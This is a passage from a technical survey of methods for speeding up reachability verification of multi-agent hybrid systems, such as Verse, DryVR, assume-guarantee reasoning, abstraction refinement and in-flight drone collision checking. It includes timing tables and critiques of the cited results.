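Zhu proves that the parallel and serial algorithms return the same set, assuming that a function always returns the same result for the same input. DryVR picks its sample runs at random, so this assumption holds only if both versions use the same random numbers. Otherwise their trees may differ slightly, as the trees from two serial runs might.

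A later article, *Parallel and Incremental Verification of Hybrid Automata with Ray and Verse* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports a 6.28-fold speedup on eight cores for a scenario with 20 agents and 399 jumps. The run took 35 minutes, so a single process would have needed about 3 hours and 40 minutes. The article describes this as reachability analysis, but each agent may have started from a single state rather than a set of states, like the 12 agents in Zhu's thesis.

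Parallel computing can speed up the analysis by at most the number of processors, and the growth of the tree soon outweighs this gain. In the earlier example of car pairs on separate roads, adding a fourth pair multiplied the number of final branches by ten. Zhu proposes dividing the work by agent as well as by branch. Nine cars need nine tubes at each node, and separate processes could compute these even if the tree had only one branch. However, the smaller tasks would need more communication.

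### Reusing results from earlier runs

Designers often analyse many slightly different versions of a scenario. Zhu's *incremental verification* stores the result for each stretch between jumps, together with its initial set and global mode. A later run can reuse a stored result if the mode is the same and the new initial set lies inside the stored one.

This containment test keeps the reuse sound because, as in the fixed-point check, the tube for the larger set contains every run from the smaller one. Suppose Verse has stored a tube for a car that starts between 0 and 2 m. It can reuse the tube for a car that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 m, but not for one that starts between 1 and 3 m. The reused tube is wider than a new one would be, so it may add spurious branches.

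Zhu ran pairs of similar scenarios with seven cars, three of which react to others, and timed the second run of each pair:

| Change before the second run | One process (s) | Parallel (s) | Parallel with stored results (s) | Successful lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 383 | 106 | 24 | 100% |
| One car's initial state | 202 | 100 | 83 | 89% |
| One car's decision logic | 334 | 153 | 148 | 73% |

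Reusing stored results made repeating the same run more than four times as fast as with parallel computing alone. It saved only 17% of the running time when the initial state changed and 3% when the decision logic changed. Most lookups still succeeded, but the few that failed apparently accounted for most of the computation.

One reason is that each stored result covers all seven cars, so a change to one car can make Verse recompute the tubes of the other six. Zhu suggests recomputing tubes only for the affected agents. This should work well in Verse because an agent's flow depends only on its own state and mode.

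A stored result can pass the containment test and still be wrong if the decision logic has changed. Suppose the follower in the two-car example brakes at a gap of 12 m, and the designer raises this threshold to 15 m. The initial set and mode are unchanged, so the published algorithm would find a stored result and return the branches computed under the old rule. Zhu writes that the program recomputes when an agent shows new behaviour, so the code may check more than the published algorithm does. A sound method would keep the stored tubes, test the new guards against them, and extend any tube that the old rule had cut short.

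The published lookup does not compare the time remaining before the horizon. A tube that Verse computed with 10 seconds left is too short for a node with 20 seconds left, even if the sets and modes match.

### Shifting and rotating a stored tube

Two cars of the same type behave the same way 100 m apart on a straight road. For example, one car might start between 0 and 2 m and the other between 100 and 102 m, with equal ranges for their other variables. Adding 100 m to every position in the first car's tube then gives the second car's tube.

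In general, let γ be a shift or rotation. It is a *symmetry* of the flow if

F(γ(x), γ(d), t) = γ(F(x, d, t)),

where γ(d) is the mode for the same manoeuvre on the shifted or rotated track. Moving the car first and then letting it drive gives the same result as letting it drive first and then moving it. The tube from γ(S) is therefore γ applied to the tube from S. The containment test still applies, so a stored tube for S can serve any initial set that lies inside γ(S).

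Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues developed this idea in *Multi-agent Safety Verification Using Symmetry Transformations* (2020), which Li and colleagues cite as the source for SceneChecker. At Zhu's intersection, for example, a car that arrives from the north and goes straight on could use the tube of a car from the west, rotated by 90°. This loses no precision because a quarter turn maps boxes to boxes. A square rotated by 45° has to be enclosed in a new box, which is 41% wider than the original square.

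The condition fails if the surroundings affect the motion differently in different places or directions. A steady west wind slows a drone flying west but not one flying east, and a car may follow a tight bend less closely than a gentle one. Other vehicles and forbidden regions do not move with the tube, so the analysis must still test guards and assertions at each agent's actual position. Symmetry therefore saves time computing tubes but does not reduce the number of branches.

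With DryVR, symmetry could also strengthen the guarantee. If many agents share a learned bound, DryVR can use more simulations to learn it, and there are fewer bounds that might be wrong. But an error in a shared bound affects every agent that uses it.

### Merging branches that reach the same mode

An analysis can merge two nodes that have the same global mode into one node whose set contains both of their sets. This is sound because every run from either old node is also a run from the new one.

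Merging two sets loses no precision when they are equal, as happens when agents that do not affect each other jump at the same instant in different orders. For four pairs of cars on separate roads, merging these duplicates would reduce the number of final branches from 1,920 to 256.

An analysis could go further and merge all nodes with the same final modes, regardless of when the cars acted. Only 16 final branches would remain, but the sets being merged would now differ from one another. In the two-car example, this kind of merging led to a false collision.

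A better shape can avoid that false alarm. Kundu and colleagues combine sets using *template polyhedra*. A template is a fixed list of directions, and the polyhedron is bounded by how far the set extends in each one. If the only directions are the coordinate axes, the polyhedron is a box.

Adding the gap between the cars as another direction fixes the two-car example. One lane-change node starts with gaps of 13 to 15 m, and the other with gaps above 12 m and up to 13 m. The merged set has gaps of 12 to 15 m. A lane change reduces the gap by 9 m, so at least 3 m remain and the analysis succeeds. However, a modeller has to choose the directions, and n cars on one road have n(n − 1)/2 gaps to record.

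### Star sets for several agents

Tighter sets can save time by avoiding spurious branches. In *On multi-agent hybrid system verification*, Braught (2024) explored star sets as a way to make Verse faster. Engineering students who used Verse in a course on safe autonomy had complained most often about its speed and documentation.

Li and colleagues plan to build star sets into Verse. In preliminary work, a version called "Starred Verse" reduced the diameters of the reachable sets by up to 50% in high-dimensional scenarios.

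In the platoon of braking vehicles, the separation that Verse can guarantee shrinks by about 3.4 m with each added vehicle. If star sets halved this loss, Verse could prove seven or eight vehicles safe, instead of four, before the guarantee fell below the required 1 m.

To achieve this with star sets, Verse would need one set for the whole platoon, because the analysis loses precision mainly in the relations between vehicles. A separate set for each vehicle would record how that vehicle's position depends on its speed, but not how it depends on the other vehicles' positions. With a shared set, Verse could no longer treat the agents entirely separately. It would also have to solve a linear program to test most guards, whereas with boxes it only compares limits.

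### Verifying each agent against a promise

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* replaces the other agents with a promise about their behaviour. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*, use this rule:

If H₁ ∥ A ⊨ P and H₂ ⊨ A, then H₁ ∥ H₂ ⊨ P.

Here ∥ means that two systems run together, and ⊨ means that a system satisfies a property. The first condition requires H₁ to be safe when it runs with any system that satisfies A. The second requires H₂ to satisfy A.

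In the two-car example, H₁ is the follower, H₂ is the leader, and P requires a gap of at least 2 m. Let A be the assumption that the leader never drives slower than 4 m/s. Analyzing the follower then doesn't require the leader's decision code. The gap shrinks by at most 6 m per second, so a threshold of 14 m is enough for the lane change, as before. A separate analysis must show that the leader satisfies A.

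The choice of promise affects both analyses. A promise of only 3 m/s gives the leader more freedom, but the gap between the cars may then shrink by 7 m per second. It can shrink by 3.5 m before the next check and another 10.5 m during the lane change, so the follower needs a threshold of 16 m. A promise that is too weak can make the follower's proof fail even though the real cars are safe together.

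When the method works, each additional car requires one more analysis instead of multiplying the branches of a joint tree. The main difficulty is finding suitable promises.

Circular promises need particular care because they may not guarantee the promised behavior. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and each promises to stay in its lane as long as the other does. If both swerve at the same moment, neither has broken its promise, because each had to stay only while the other did.

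The argument becomes valid if each car's guarantee depends only on the other's past behavior. Each car must stay in its lane at step k + 1 if the other has stayed in its lane up to step k. If both start in their lanes, it follows by induction that both stay there. In Verse, several jumps can happen at the same instant, so the induction would have to count jumps as well as time steps. Bogomolov and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because it requires H₂ to satisfy its guarantee whatever H₁ does.

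Road traffic has promises of this kind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, prescribes minimum distances between vehicles under worst-case assumptions about how the others move. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues point out in their work on compatibility testing that such contracts commit everyone to one way of resolving conflicts. Developers also have to agree on them before deployment, which makes them hard to apply to human drivers.

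Testing every agent against the same reference agent cannot replace a contract. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues show this with points in a plane that count as safe if they are at most a distance δ apart. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each pass the test at distance δ from it, yet be 2δ apart. Similarly, two cars could each be safe next to a reference car that always gives way, but still collide with each other.

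### Replacing several modes with one

Bogomolov and colleagues construct the promise automatically by merging modes of the controller. Unlike merging branches, this changes the model before the analysis begins.

In their small example, a controller sets the speed v of a variable x to 1, 2 or 3 every 10 seconds. After n rounds, there are 3ⁿ branches. The abstraction replaces the three modes with one in which v can take any value from 1 to 3, so the analysis follows only one branch. The abstraction is precise enough to prove that x stays below 4,000 for the first 1,000 seconds, because x can increase by at most 3,000 in that time.

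The abstraction would be too imprecise for some properties. If x starts at 0, the real controller brings it to exactly 10, 20 or 30 after the first round. The abstraction allows every value between 10 and 30, so checking a property that forbids x = 15 at that moment would raise a false alarm.

*Abstraction refinement* deals with such cases in a loop:

1. Analyse the system with the merged controller. If it is safe, the original system is safe too.
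2. If the computed sets reach an unsafe state, compute the sets along the same path with the original controller.
3. If the path still reaches an unsafe state, report it. Otherwise, split a merged mode that allowed the false path and start again.

In the worst case, the loop splits every merged mode and ends up with the original system. A reported path may still be a false alarm.

Bogomolov and colleagues tested this abstraction in SpaceEx on 36 versions of a network of tanks, with 17 to 21 continuous variables. It was faster in 33 of them. In one safe case that needed no refinement, the time fell from 609 to 158 seconds, and in another from 780 to 15 seconds. The worst case needed seven refinements, and the time rose from 707 to 2,159 seconds.

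These tests involve one controller and one network of tanks, so they do not show how large the benefit would be in traffic scenarios. For example, merging a drone's upward and downward moves into one mode would allow it to fly at any height in between, which could easily cause a false alarm involving a drone on the middle track.

### Searching only for paths to an unsafe mode

Kundu and colleagues also use abstraction refinement, but they leave out the continuous motion at first. Their tool describes each component's modes and jumps as a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which finds the sequences of jumps that could lead to the unsafe mode. If the reachable sets along a sequence show that some jump is impossible, the solver also excludes every longer sequence with the same beginning.

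The tool never builds the joint automaton. In the three-object example from the previous section, that automaton would have 216 modes, but the search along one of the two candidate paths covers only 10. One logical step can also contain several independent jumps, so the solver doesn't have to list all their possible orders.

The table compares the tool with SpaceEx. "Unsafe" means that the computed sets touch an unsafe state:

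| System | Joint modes | Result | SpaceEx (s) | Kundu and colleagues (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five navigating objects | 59,049 | Unsafe | over 1,200 | 3.4 |
| Five navigating objects | 59,049 | Safe | over 1,200 | 60.7 |
| Reactor with ten control rods | 649,539 | Unsafe | over 1,200 | 29.8 |
| Reactor with ten control rods | 649,539 | Safe | 0.12 | 6.4 |
| Oscillator with 64 filters | 4 | Unsafe | 3.0 | 22.7 |

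The method helps most when the system can reach many modes and only some of them lie on a path to the unsafe mode. It does not help with the oscillator, which has only four joint modes. In the safe reactor, SpaceEx presumably reaches few modes, so it finishes before the other tool has ruled out all the candidate paths.

Different paths often begin with the same jumps, so the tool also stores and reuses the sets it has already computed. In the hardest navigation problem, this reduced the number of continuous post computations from 10,528 to 1,532 and the time from 3,054 to 662 seconds. It made almost no difference in many of the easier problems.

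Two assumptions make the method difficult to apply to cars and drones. The first is that components share no continuous variables and influence each other only through jumps that they make together. This rules out a rule such as "change lane when the other car is close", which compares the positions of two components. The second is that the search has a particular unsafe mode as its target. Two cars can come too close in almost any mode, so the solver would have few paths to exclude.

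### Checking for collisions in flight

A swarm can also do part of the analysis during flight. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested this outdoors with eight small drones, each carrying a Raspberry Pi computer and a low-power radio. Every 0.5 seconds, each drone computes a box that should contain all its possible positions and velocities over the next 4 seconds. It broadcasts this box to the others and compares it with the boxes it receives. If another drone's box overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

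The computation starts from the measured state, with an allowance for GPS error. The drone first computes a large box using a single 4-second step. It then repeats the calculation, halving the step length each time to tighten the box, until it has used about 5 milliseconds. It therefore always has a result to send, even if its processor is busy.

A complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, of which the broadcast took 300 to 500. In the second round of flights, however, the slowest message for each drone took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, so a box could arrive with only 1.2 of its 4 seconds left.

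About 40% of the messages were lost. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages arrives with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Phillips and colleagues use this to calculate the longest allowable interval between messages, which is (T + τ)/4 for a time window T and a broadcast delay τ.

This formula has the wrong sign for the delay, because a late message leaves less time to react. The limit on the interval should be (T − τ)/4. For a delay of 0.5 seconds, this gives 0.875 seconds instead of 1.125, and the drones' interval of 0.5 seconds satisfies both limits. For the longest delay of 2.8 seconds, however, the correct limit is 0.3 seconds, which the drones' interval exceeds. Neither formula includes the time a drone needs to brake.

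The study covered 140 individual drone flights, including six flights of the whole swarm. To force collisions, the ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. If these were independent trials, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% at 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because drones in the same flight share weather and a radio network.

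Each drone compares its own box with those of the others, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of drones. From the first round of timings, Phillips and colleagues calculate that the processor could handle 3,968 drones. The slower box comparisons in the second round would reduce this to about 630. They expect the radio network to become overloaded well before either limit.

This approach loses most of what the execution tree provides. The motion model has no decision logic and assumes that a drone roughly keeps its current velocity. If a drone starts to climb, its last box may be wrong until the next message arrives. Verse would analyze both the climb and the descent before takeoff. The in-flight check also does not prove that braking resolves the conflict, and braking might fail if, for example, a third drone is close behind.

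It is also less precise about time, because each message contains one box for the whole 4 seconds. For a drone flying at 10 m/s along one axis, with errors of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 m/s in velocity, the box is 49 m long. Another drone that crosses this path 3 seconds later would trigger the brakes, even though the two would never meet.

In return, a drone needs no information about how the others make decisions, and it starts from a measured position instead of a wide initial set. An analysis before deployment could supply some of the missing guarantees by modeling the braking rule as decision logic, treating late and lost messages as non-deterministic choices, and checking whether the drones always stop in time.
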